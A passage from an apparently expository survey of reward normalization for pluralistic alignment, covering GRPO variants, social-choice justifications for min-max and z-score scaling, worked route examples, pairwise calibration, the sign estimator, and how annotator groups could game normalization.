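|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without the division, the third group's average is 2.8 times that of the others. GRPO's division reduces this ratio to 1.7.

The last column shows that P-GRPO doesn't correct the imbalance either. If a group's pass rate is the same on every prompt, its history has a mean of $\rho$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, as a large batch does, so the two methods give identical advantages.

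Any benefit must therefore come from something the example leaves out, possibly differences in difficulty between prompts. For the group with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 on different prompts, GRPO separates passes from failures by 3.33 points on every prompt, while P-GRPO separates them by 2. Yet the average absolute advantage rises from 0.6 under GRPO to 1 under P-GRPO. The increase comes from shifting the advantages of all responses to a prompt up or down together, which doesn't help the model distinguish better responses from worse ones, so the average absolute advantage is a poor measure of a group's influence.

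Small batches are another possible source. With a pass rate of 0.1, a batch of eight responses contains no passes 43% of the time. GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero, so the batch provides no training signal. P-GRPO gives each response an advantage of −0.33, so training still makes those failures less likely. The remaining possibility is that the version of GRPO used for comparison mixed several groups in one baseline.

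### The MovieLens experiment

The paper's main test uses MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. The researchers sorted the viewers into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. The model, Qwen3-8B, was given a viewer's profile and recent films and had to pick the next film that person watched from four candidates. The reward was 1 point for the right film and up to 0.1 for correct formatting. The gap in the table is the highest cluster accuracy minus the lowest.

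| Method | Source of the mean and standard deviation | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The batch | 0.719 | 0.125 |
| Stratified GRPO | Each cluster's part of the batch | 0.737 | 0.112 |
| One shared history | All earlier rewards | 0.730 | 0.101 |
| P-GRPO, 10 clusters | The cluster's earlier rewards | 0.757 | 0.113 |
| P-GRPO, 20 clusters | The cluster's earlier rewards | 0.757 | 0.069 |
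| P-GRPO, 50 clusters | The cluster's earlier rewards | 0.741 | 0.269 |
| P-GRPO, random cluster labels | The random cluster's earlier rewards | 0.720 | 0.184 |

P-GRPO with ten clusters was 3.8 percentage points more accurate than GRPO, a statistically significant improvement. The 1.8-point gain from stratified GRPO, which normalizes each cluster separately within the batch, was not significant at the 5% level. The paper also gives accuracies of 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO with the same model and four candidates, which would make the advantage 2 points.

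According to the paper's formulas, every response in a sampled batch belongs to the same preference group, so stratifying the batch should change nothing. But the paper treats stratification as a separate method, which implies that the GRPO baseline mixed preference groups. If so, nearly half of P-GRPO's gain might come from separating the groups, and the rest from using a longer history.

The evidence on equality is weaker. The paper calls P-GRPO the most equitable method, but stratified GRPO and a single history shared by all clusters both had slightly smaller gaps. The gaps also appear noisy. The paper notes that P-GRPO with random labels should be equivalent to one shared history, yet the gaps for those two versions were 0.184 and 0.101, a difference about seven times as large as the one between GRPO and P-GRPO. The gap of 0.269 with 50 clusters fits the paper's explanation that very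 small clusters supply too little data.

Clusters of film viewers are also a weak substitute for groups that disagree about values. Each viewer's next film is recorded, and the model can make a different prediction for each viewer. The experiment measures how well the model predicts behavior, not how it handles disagreement over a response that everyone will receive.

In three text-generation tasks, P-GRPO's advantage in word overlap with reference texts was smaller and less consistent. The researchers used a language model to compare its output with GRPO's on two of these tasks, and P-GRPO's won in every cluster. Across two judges and three versions of the judging instructions, its overall win rate was 50–56% for song descriptions and 67–75% for book reviews. The clusters in the book task were star ratings, so they represent opinions of a book rather than kinds of people.

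### Removing the division

Dividing by each batch's standard deviation can do harm if the rewards come from a noisy reward model. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats each reward as a true value plus an error. The division gives every prompt the same total variance, whether that variance comes from real differences or from errors.

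Suppose the errors have a variance of 0.25 on every prompt. On a prompt where the true rewards have a variance of 1, errors make up 20% of the total variance. On a prompt where the responses are almost equally good and the true variance is 0.04, they make up 86%. After the division, the rewards on both prompts have the same spread, so the model learns about as much from the second prompt's errors as from the first prompt's real differences.

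Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley-Terry reward model, sampling eight responses per prompt. They also tried multiplying the quality reward by a measure of how much each response differed from the others in its batch. The first two result columns show win rates on AlpacaEval and on ArenaHard's creative writing prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last column shows the number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, which tests variety.

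| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality | No | **52.6%** | **68.1%** | **2.28** |
| Quality × diversity | Yes | 51.6% | **69.7%** | 3.35 |
| Quality × diversity | No | **55.2%** | 68.8% | **5.49** |

Removing the division improved every result except one, where the drop was within the margin of error. It made little difference on math problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, as the explanation predicts. Removing the division also changes the average update size, which could account for part of the improvement.

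Li and colleagues used one reward model for everyone. With several annotator groups, removing the division would bring back unequal scales. A developer could instead use two-step normalization, with one fixed divisor for each group. This would equalize the groups' overall scales without magnifying errors on prompts where a group has little preference. It would not help a group whose scores are noisy on every prompt. No one has yet compared two-step normalization with the other methods on real annotator groups.

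### When the reward depends on the batch

In some forms of pluralistic alignment, a model's answers should reproduce the range of opinion in a population. A single response can't be representative in this sense, so its reward has to depend on the other responses in the batch. The classical argument for subtracting the mean reward no longer holds in this case.

Gao and colleagues tested this with GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered as a randomly selected adult from a given country. If a share $t(y)$ of that country's respondents chose answer $y$, the reward for the $i$-th of $K$ sampled answers was

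$$r_i = 2\,t(y_i)-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbf 1[y_j=y_i]$$

The first term rewards popular answers, and the second penalizes repeating another sample's answer. The average reward is highest when the model's answers match the country's distribution.

GRPO changes what the model is trained toward because it subtracts the mean reward. With two samples, both answers get the same penalty if they match and neither gets one if they differ, so the subtraction cancels the penalty. The first answer's advantage is then $t(y_1)-t(y_2)$, which always favors the more popular answer.

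Larger batches restore only part of the penalty. Gao and colleagues derive the distribution at which training settles. For a question with two options, their formula gives these shares for the less popular one:

| Share of people choosing it | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples | Very large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 20% | 27% | 30% |
| 30% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

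The experiment confirmed the collapse. The researchers trained on 32,372 combinations of question and country and tested on 510 new questions, measuring the squared distance between the model's distribution and the human one. The untrained model's error was 0.20. GRPO with two samples raised it to 0.49, and on 97% of test items the model gave the same answer at least 90% of the time. With four or eight samples, the error was 0.18.

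These runs did not divide by the standard deviation, so that step did not cause the errors. Restoring it gave similar or slightly worse errors of 0.51 with two samples and 0.21 with four. Subtracting the mean can therefore suppress minority opinions on its own, even when the reward is designed to preserve them.

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, Team-GRPO, gives each response credit for its effect on the whole batch. Let $R(B)$ be the batch's total reward and $R(B\setminus y_i)$ the total if response $i$ had not been there. The advantage is

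$$A_i = R(B)-\frac{K}{K-1}\,R(B\setminus y_i)$$

With two samples, removing one leaves nothing to compare, so the method estimates the second term from the remaining response and other prompts. Team-GRPO reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.08 for all three batch sizes.

Ordinary group reward models don't have this problem, because they score each response separately. It would arise if a developer applied the max-min rule to a whole batch, for example by giving every response a reward equal to the average score from the lowest-scoring group. All the rewards in the batch would then be identical, so GRPO would set every advantage to zero.

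## Which fairness criteria could govern the choice

Every way of combining groups' scores treats something as equal between the groups. Min-max normalization gives the distance from worst response to best the same value for every group. Z-scoring does the same for one standard deviation, and summing raw scores does it for one point. Economists and philosophers have defended all three assumptions, though mostly for individual people or moral theories rather than annotator groups.

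### Min-max normalization and relative utilitarianism

The case for adding scores at all usually starts from a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose each person and a planner who chooses for everyone rank lotteries over outcomes according to the standard axioms of expected utility. If the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that the theorem does not determine the weights, so the planner may nearly ignore a person with "bad taste" or give extra weight to someone whose preferences differ sharply from everyone else's.

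Relative utilitarianism fixes the weights by setting each person's worst outcome to 0 and best outcome to 1, then adding the results. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derive this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They mainly weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives, so that the strength of people's preferences can affect the result. They argue that we can only claim one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x by comparing x and y with other alternatives. On this view, a rule that counts strength of preference must let the comparison between two responses depend on other responses.

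Börgers and Choo give a simpler derivation based on an exchange rate between people. They ask how much probability the planner would take away from one person's best outcome, and give to that person's worst, in return for a small shift the other way for someone else. Under relative utilitarianism, the rate is always one to one. They reach this result from four axioms:

- Pareto: the planner respects unanimous preferences.
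- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- Invariance: the rate stays the same if people change their minds only about redundant alternatives, meaning ones that everybody considers equivalent to some lottery over the others.
- Anonymity: the planner treats everyone alike.

The first two axioms imply a weighted sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1, in which each person's weight can depend only on that person's own preferences. Invariance makes each person's weight constant, and anonymity makes all the weights equal. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people, but a language model has enough possible responses to meet the second condition. Börgers and Choo claim that a planner who follows the axioms must be a relative utilitarian, but they do not claim that the axioms are morally right.

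For annotator groups, separability is the axiom most open to question because it rules out giving a group extra weight for having unusual preferences, which is Börgers and Choo's own example of minority protection. The max-min rule weights groups by how they compare with one another, so a developer who wants that kind of protection has to reject separability.

Aziz (2019) lists other reasons for normalizing in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*. One is that it resembles giving each voter one vote, and another is that it provides a guarantee that requires no comparison between people. If an outcome reaches 90% of the highest possible sum of normalized scores, no other outcome could raise every group's gain over its worst response by more than about 11%. This holds whatever the groups' true scales are, but it is a weak guarantee because an outcome that gives one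 group everything and another nothing can satisfy it.

The best-known objection to the 0-to-1 scale is that other scales also look fair. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who suggested that one could just as well set each person's worst option to 0 and the sum of their utilities to 1. With a fixed number of options, this amounts to dividing by the distance between the mean and the worst score.

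The article's reply is that Sen's scale treats mirror-image preferences differently. Suppose one group scores one response out of ten 1 and the rest 0, while another group scores one response 0 and the rest 1. On Sen's scale, the gap between the two scores becomes 10 for the first group and 1.1 for the second. Min-max normalization gives both groups a gap of 1, which seems right, since each group singles out one response. This is an argument against Sen's scale, but not a reason to prefer the range to the standard deviation, which also treats the two groups alike.

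### Variance normalization and equal say

The article defends variance normalization with a principle of equal say, which holds that parties with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. One of its examples compares average and total utilitarianism, which rank populations by average and total well-being. Total utilitarianism decides almost every real choice that affects population size if we assume that the two theories agree about the stakes in a world with one person. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people, average utilitarianism decides almost all of these choices, so neither assumption gives the theories equal say.

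Besides measuring how far a party's scores are from a set of equal scores, the article uses an argument from voting power. It considers the effect of giving a party slightly more credence when the division of the remaining credence is unknown. If equal say means an equal chance of changing the decision, each party's scores should be divided by the average difference between two options. If equal say also depends on how much better the new decision is for the party, the divisor should be the standard deviation. The article considers the second interpretation more natural, because a party should care more about winning an important decision than a trivial one.

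They also consider the objection that some theories have more at stake than others. We can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so a theory that considers a decision unimportant should have little say in it. Fairness applies to annotator groups because they consist of people, but differences in stakes still matter. If one group really cares less, equal say gives its preferences more weight than their strength justifies.

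The authors' answer depends on what normalization is for. It could be meant to measure how strongly the parties feel, to provide a fair procedure that deliberately ignores differences in strength, or to allow a decision when there is no fact about those differences. Equal say clearly supports the last two uses, but the authors disagree about the first. A developer can therefore defend z-scoring more easily as a fair procedure than as a measurement of how much groups care. Even that defense is tentative. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three authors, describes their search for a principled method as a failure in a certain sense.

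Ecoffet and Lehman's "proportional say" is a related idea. In one of their methods, each theory gets a limited number of votes for a series of decisions, and votes can be saved for the decisions with the highest stakes under that theory. They found two flaws in this method. Raising the stakes for one theory may not increase its say relative to the others, and a good compromise may be impossible to choose if no theory ranks it first. They attribute both flaws to tactical voting, which variance voting avoids by computing the votes directly from each theory's scores.

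### Raw scores and intensity

The argument for raw scores is that a large loss to one group matters more than a small gain to another. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) take this view in *The Sign Estimator*, where they aim to maximize the population's average utility. They cite Harsanyi's theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that a point on one person's scale should count the same as a point on another's.

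Harsanyi also argued from a choice behind a veil of ignorance, where people don't know who in society they will be. That argument assumes that everyone behind the veil would have the same preferences about being a given person in a given situation. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that this assumption is much disputed.

Aouad and colleagues show that standard training on pooled data discounts the strength of users' preferences. In their example, 70% of users prefer one option by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by much more. The pooled model ranks the majority's option higher no matter how much the minority loses.

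They also prove, more generally, that the pooled model learns a weighted average of users' preferences when utilities are linear in a response's features and the differences between responses are normally distributed. Each user's weight is the average variance of that user's choices, which is low for people who choose decisively.

Aouad and colleagues' formula implies that users with extremely strong preferences still influence the model, although the paper concludes that the model ignores them. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a user's utility differences. For large $s$, the user's weight shrinks in proportion to $1/s$, so the weight multiplied by the preferences approaches a fixed size instead of zero. A user with $s = 10$ influences the average about 1.9 times as much as one with $s = 1$, rather than 10 times as much. For users with very strong preferences, pooled training therefore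 has nearly the same effect as z-scoring each user.

One objection to raw scores is that a large fitted gap may not mean strong feelings. Another is moral, and it applies even if the feelings are as strong as the scores suggest. A developer may want to limit the influence of a "utility monster", the philosophical term for someone whose preferences are so strong that they would override everyone else's.

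### An intense minority and a mildly opposed majority

Suppose an assistant asked for directions can suggest either a short route with stairs or a longer step-free one. Walkers make up 80% of users and prefer the stairs by 1 point. Wheelchair users make up 20% and prefer the step-free route by 10 points. On a typical prompt, the walkers' scores for the two responses differ by 4 points.

The next table shows the weighted support for the stairs, then for the step-free route, as the wheelchair users' scores vary. Each group's weight is its share of users. "All prompts" means dividing a group's scores by its average range over all prompts.

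| Wheelchair users' scores | Gap here | Typical gap | Raw scores | Min-max, all prompts | Min-max, this prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preferences on this topic | 10 | 4 | 0.8 to **2.0** | 0.20 to **0.50** | **0.8** to 0.2 |
| Strong preferences on every topic | 10 | 40 | 0.8 to **2.0** | **0.20** to 0.05 | **0.8** to 0.2 |
| As in the first row, but compressed to a tenth | 1 | 0.4 | **0.8** to 0.2 | 0.20 to **0.50** | **0.8** to 0.2 |

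Z-scoring gives the same winners, because the standard deviation of two scores is always half their range.

In the last row, something like heavy regularization on a small dataset has compressed the minority's scores. Raw scores would make the minority look indifferent, so normalizing over all prompts protects it. In the first row, this normalization is harmless, because the wheelchair users care more about this prompt than about most others and it preserves that difference.

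In the second row, normalization removes the minority's reason for priority. The wheelchair users may have more at stake in every answer because they depend on the assistant more, or they may be exaggerating. Their scores look the same in both cases. A developer who normalizes treats any overall difference in intensity as irrelevant, whether or not it is real.

Scaling each prompt separately always favors the majority here, because it reduces a choice between two responses to a vote.

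### Groups or people

If the developer gives the two groups equal weight instead, scaling on this prompt alone produces a tie. Each wheelchair user then has four times as much say as each walker. Whether that is fair depends on whether each group or each person should have an equal say.

Equal weight per group makes the result depend on where the developer draws the boundaries, even when nobody's opinion changes. If the developer splits the walkers into older and younger people with identical scores, the stairs get two thirds of the weight. Splitting the wheelchair users into manual and powered chair users instead gives the step-free route two thirds.

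Weighting by population fixes this if the new groups have the same normalized scores as the old one. It doesn't help if a group contains people who disagree. Suppose 40 of group G's 60 members prefer response A and the other 20 prefer B, while all 40 members of group H prefer B. Each person scores their preferred response 1 and the other 0.

| Method | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize each group's average, then weight by size | **60** | 40 |
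| The same, after splitting G into people who prefer A and people who prefer B | 40 | **60** |
| Add up everyone's scores | 40 | **60** |

Group G's average scores are only a third of a point apart, but normalization stretches the gap to a full point, so all 60 members count as supporters of A. This resembles an election in which the winner of each district takes all its votes. To give people an equal say, a developer would have to normalize each person's scores and average them within each group, without normalizing the averages again. That requires enough data from each person to estimate their individual scale.

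Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, proposes the axiom that if two separate groups each prefer A to B, the combined group must also prefer A. Adding up people's normalized scores satisfies this axiom, and Dhillon derives relative utilitarianism from it together with anonymity and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. However, Börgers and Choo report errors in the published main result and its proof, and say they don't know whether these can be repaired.

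Population weights should be based on the people the model will serve, who may differ from the people who labeled the data. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that labeler populations are often uneven because of gaps in access and participation. Equal group weights avoid this problem and give a small community real influence, but they also give much of the power to whoever defines the groups.

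In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use no predefined groups. They infer which population shares are consistent with the recorded comparisons, then train a policy that reflects opinions in proportion to those shares. In the example above, a fully proportional policy would produce B 60% of the time and A 40%. Their method can also shift gradually toward always producing the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other in pairwise comparisons (here, B). A proportional policy produces the minority's preferred response some of the time, but each person still receives only A or B.

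### Equal influence and equal outcomes

A developer could equalize a result, such as the reward model's accuracy for each group, instead of equalizing influence. Li, Fang and colleagues audited reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and found that agreement with the models can be much higher for some groups than for others.

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) try to remove such differences in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. They train a single reward model with a penalty that grows when groups' results differ. The results concern the probability that the model assigns to the response people actually preferred, and the paper offers three constraints:

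- Demographic parity requires this probability to have the same average in every group.
- Equalized odds requires the same average separately for comparisons the model gets right and those it gets wrong.
- Counterfactual fairness requires it among people who share an attribute that the developer allows to matter, such as age. Despite the name, this version compares groups and does not ask what would happen if a person's gender or race were different.

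The researchers trained on PRISM and tested on BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. With demographic parity as a constraint, the bias score on ambiguous questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2b, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on those questions fell by less than a point for Gemma and rose for the other two. The baselines were the original language models, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary reward training rather than the constraint. BBQ also doesn't measure how well a model serves the groups whose preferences trained it.

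Equal accuracy can be an awkward goal when groups disagree. Suppose a single reward model gives the stairs, the walkers' choice, a 70% chance of being preferred, which leaves 30% for the wheelchair users' choice. On that prompt alone, the model can treat the groups equally only by giving each route 50%. Over many prompts, it can match each group's preferences equally often, but it may match the wheelchair users' preferences mainly on questions that matter little to them.

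Groups can be unequally satisfied even when their reward models are perfectly accurate and they have equal influence. In the next example, three groups each have their own perfectly accurate reward model, and their normalized scores have the same range and standard deviation.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum with equal weights | Sum with double weight for group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
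| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | **2.0** | 2.0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | **2.4** |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Under equal weights, the winner is response A, which gives group 3 nothing. Response C satisfies all groups equally, but it wins only if group 3's weight is between 1.33 and 3 times that of each other group. The developer therefore has to choose between equal weights and equal satisfaction. Choosing C over A also lowers average satisfaction from 0.67 to 0.6.

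Researchers have tested equal satisfaction in federated training, where a central server combines rewards from separate groups. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a fairness index that equals 1 when all groups receive identical rewards. Weights that adapt to how well the model has served each group often brought the index to 0.99, and they improved the worst-off group's score compared with a plain average. *APPA* (2026) gives more weight to under-served groups while the index is below a threshold, then returns to a plain average. It does not use the plain average throughout because an average can hide a badly served group.

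A high index is not enough on its own, because response D would also score 1. Identical rewards mean equal satisfaction only if they are on a common scale, and separately trained reward models do not share one. The 2025 evaluation instead computes rewards with standard measures such as Wasserstein distance, which apply the same formula to every group.

Equal satisfaction also depends on the zero point. In the first version of the route example, a policy suggests the stairs 91% of the time if it equalizes raw gains over each group's worse option, but only 9% of the time if it equalizes raw losses from each group's better option.

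### Pairwise calibration

Some methods avoid comparing groups' scores altogether. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses a set of reward functions with weights that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The training objective is the average squared difference between the two:

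$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf 1[r_j(x,y)>r_j(x,y')]-p^*(x,y,y')\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward function $r_j$, and $p^*$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. Only the order of each function's scores matters, so rescaling the scores changes nothing. The method also needs no group labels, so no one has to decide where one group ends and another begins.

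Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward functions needed for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, so they add functions one at a time to reduce the remaining error. In their experiments, the resulting sets were better calibrated than the best possible single function.

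The method does not account for how strongly people prefer an option. If the fitted gaps in the route example describe how people choose, walkers favor the stairs in 73% of their choices and wheelchair users in almost none, so about 58% of all choices favor the stairs. A calibrated set gives the stairs 58% of the weight whether the step-free route is a convenience for wheelchair users or the only route they can take.

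It also produces several policies, one for each reward function, and the developer still has to decide how to use them. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing users several answers or merging them into one, choosing the policy that fits a user's stated preferences, or picking a policy at random according to the weights. Letting wheelchair users choose would solve the route problem, but merging the answers raises the question of compromise again.

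The functions may not represent anyone's actual views, either. Suppose half of annotators prefer formal answers on one prompt, and half prefer long answers on another. One calibrated set has a function that scores formal and long answers higher, and another that scores casual and short answers higher. A second set pairs formal with short and casual with long. Both sets match the recorded shares exactly, even if every real annotator fits the first.

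Halpern and colleagues show that a developer can remove reward functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This keeps extreme views from getting a policy of their own. But a small minority with unusual preferences could look like extreme outliers, so pruning may exclude the people pluralistic methods are meant to include.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward model but train it with a different method, the sign estimator. Standard training fits the model to the share of people who choose each response. The sign estimator instead fits it to predict as many individual choices as possible, which means favoring the majority's choice in each pair. Whether that majority is 51% or 99%, it determines only which response should score higher.

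This ranks options correctly by average utility if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that differences of the same size in opposite directions are equally common. The chance that a random person chooses A is then above 50% exactly when A has the higher average utility. Bell-shaped distributions of preferences meet this condition, and so do two groups of equal size. If half of users preferred the stairs by 1 point and half preferred the step-free route by 10, 37% of choices would favor the stairs, and the estimator would correctly select the step-free route.

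With 80% walkers, the symmetry no longer holds. The average utility still favors the step-free route by 1.2 points, but 58% of choices favor the stairs, so the estimator selects the stairs. The same happens in the example Aouad and colleagues use to criticize standard training, where a 70% majority has a mild preference and a 30% minority has an intense one. Both methods select the option with the majority of recorded choices when there are only two options, so the sign estimator doesn't protect a small, intense minority.

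In a simulation with personas modeled on real people, where symmetry was not guaranteed, the sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true preference vectors from 63 to 41 degrees.

The estimator assumes that everyone's choices contain the same amount of random error. This avoids the need to measure each group's scale, but the estimator can still treat consistent choices as strong preferences. In general, it recovers only the order of responses, but with linear utilities it recovers everything except one overall scale, which a developer can absorb into $\beta$.

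### Criteria and methods compared

The table compares the methods. The "Splitting" column shows whether a method's result stays the same when a developer divides a group into parts with identical preferences. The last column gives each method's result in the first version of the route example, with population weights for the three kinds of sum and no KL penalty.

| Method | What it treats as equal | Affected by a group's score scale | Counts strength of preference | Unchanged by splitting | Route |
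|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | One score point | Yes | Yes, as measured | With population weights | Step-free |
| Min-max or z-scoring, all prompts | Each group's overall range or spread | No | Relative to the group's other preferences | With population weights | Step-free |
| Min-max or z-scoring, each prompt | Each group's range or spread on every prompt | No | Only within a prompt | With population weights | Stairs |
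| Equal reward accuracy | The reward model's accuracy for each group | No group scores | No | Yes | Indifferent, if required on this prompt |
| Equal satisfaction | Each group's final score | Yes | Yes, as measured | Yes | Stairs 9% or 91% of the time, depending on the zero point |
| Pairwise calibration | Each annotator's ranking | No group scores | No | Yes | Stairs 58% of the time, if policies are picked at random |
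| Sign estimator | Each recorded choice | Assumes one scale for everyone | Only through consistency | Yes | Stairs |

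## How a group could game the normalization

A group that knows how a developer combines scores may get a better result by misreporting its preferences. If the developer adds raw scores, the group can exaggerate. In the six-response example, group A could multiply its scores by 10, and response a would then total 12 points and response f 10. Min-max normalization and z-scoring both cancel any constant factor, so multiplying the scores would gain nothing. Aziz lists this among the reasons for normalizing. He adds that under a rule favoring the worst-off party, parties can gain by scaling their scores down. Normalizing prevents that too.

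Normalization can't cancel a change in the relative sizes of the gaps between a group's scores.

### Pretending to be selective

Under z-scoring, group A does better by hiding that it likes b and c. The table shows the total for each response under three possible reports from group A, while group B reports honestly. The last column uses group A's true preferences and assumes the trained policy samples responses with $\beta = 1$.

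| Group A's report for a to f | a | b and c | d and e | f | Group A's true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 (honest) | 2.55 | 2.00 | 0 | **2.74** | 0.61 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | **3.23** | 0 | 0 | 2.74 | 0.61 |
| 1, 1, 1, ½, ½, 0 | **3.23** | 2.68 | 1.34 | 2.74 | 0.70 |

The false report in the second row changes the winner from response f to response a, so group A gets 1 point instead of 0 if the system always gives the top response. The false report works because z-scoring gives a group more weight for each response it likes when it likes only a few. To produce this report, group A's annotators would choose a over b 73% of the time instead of half the time, and choose between b and d at random instead of favoring b.

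If the policy samples with $\beta = 1$, the same lie gains nothing, because a becomes more common only at the expense of b and c, which group A likes just as much. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lie raises group A's average from 0.13 to 0.99. The report in the third row helps even with $\beta = 1$. It moves d and e halfway up the scale, which reduces the standard deviation and gives group A's opposition to f more weight.

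Group B can respond by misreporting too. If group A reports liking only *a* and group B hides its mild liking for *a*, then *a* and *f* tie at 2.68.

Z-scoring leaves more room for such lies when the reference set is large. With $n$ equally weighted reference responses, a group can push two of them up to $\sqrt{2n}$ standard deviations apart by placing all the others halfway between. The maximum gap is about 3.5 with six responses and 14 with a hundred. A group that honestly likes half the responses gets a gap of 2. Under min-max normalization, the gap can't exceed 1.

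Under min-max normalization, a group can gain by misreporting only if some of its true scores fall between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with three groups, response A beat response C by 2.0 to 1.8, and every group scored C at 0.6. If group 3 reports a 1 for C instead, C wins with 2.2, and group 3 gets a response it truly scores at 0.6 rather than 0. In this case, misreporting leads to the outcome that satisfies all groups equally.

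### A game with normalized reward models

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* that such incentives are common. They imagine a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as departments of a firm or hospitals in a city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members. The company maximizes the sum of the groups' average scores, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Each group's reported scores can't be negative, and they must either add up to 1 over all responses or have a maximum of 1.

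Neither a maximum of 1 nor a fixed sum forces a group's lowest score to be 0. Theorem 4.2 shows that if a group's lowest score is above 0 and the group is not indifferent between all responses, it has a false report that gives it a better result than an honest one, whatever the other groups report. With a maximum of 1, the group lowers the score of its least-liked response. With a fixed sum, it also adds the same amount to the score of its favorite.

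In the case with a maximum of 1, lowering the score of a group's least-liked response makes the trained model produce that response less often and every other response more often. Since the group likes some of the others more, its average true score rises. For example, suppose a group truly scores three equally likely responses 1, 0.6 and 0.2, the other groups are indifferent, and $\beta = 1$. Reporting 0 for the last response reduces its probability from 21% to 18% and raises the group's true average from 0.70 to 0.72.

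Min-max normalization closes this loophole, because every group's lowest score is already 0. Theorem 4.3 covers that case. It defines a quantity $t(y)$ that measures whether the group would gain by reporting a slightly higher score for response $y$. With a KL penalty, the general formula simplifies to

$$t(y)=\frac{r_g(y)-V_g(\pi^*)}{\beta}$$

A group gains by overstating its score for any response it likes more than its current average and understating its score for any response it likes less. When the maximum score is 1, honest reporting is therefore suboptimal if the group has a score strictly between 0 and 1 that differs from its average. The proof changes only that score, so it also applies to min-max normalized scores. The conditions are stricter when scores must add up to a fixed total, because raising one score then requires lowering another.

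Sun and colleagues tested two kinds of lie with Llama-2-7B. A group either overstated its size or subtracted part of the other group's scores from its own. The simulated groups cared about harmlessness or humor in one task, and about the faithfulness or overall quality of summaries in another. To save computation, the researchers trained a model on each reward, blended the models in various proportions, and chose the best blend for the reported preferences. Both lies could raise the lying group's true score.

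In a further test, a group of three valued helpfulness, a group of two valued harmlessness, and a group of one valued humor. When the largest group reported honestly, its members' combined score was 2.66 out of 3. When it overstated its size by half, that score rose to 3.00, and the groups' total welfare fell from 3.08 to 3.00. No people took part in these experiments, so they show that a group can benefit from lying but not how often anyone would do it.

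### Making liars pay

Sun and colleagues restore honesty by charging each group for the loss it causes the others. Let $W_{-g}(\pi)$ be the other groups' weighted total minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Group $g$ then pays

$$p_g=\max_\pi W_{-g}(\pi)-W_{-g}(\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy trained on everyone's reports. This adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment from auction theory. A simple case with two groups of equal size and no penalty shows how it works:

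| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Honest total | Total if group 1 reports 0 for q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | **1.2** |
| q | 0.5 | 1 | **1.5** | 1.0 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If group 1 is honest, q wins. Group 1 gets 0.5 and pays nothing, because q is group 2's favorite. If group 1 lies, p wins and group 1 gets 1. But group 2 then gets 0.2 instead of 1, so group 1 pays the 0.8 difference and keeps only 0.2.

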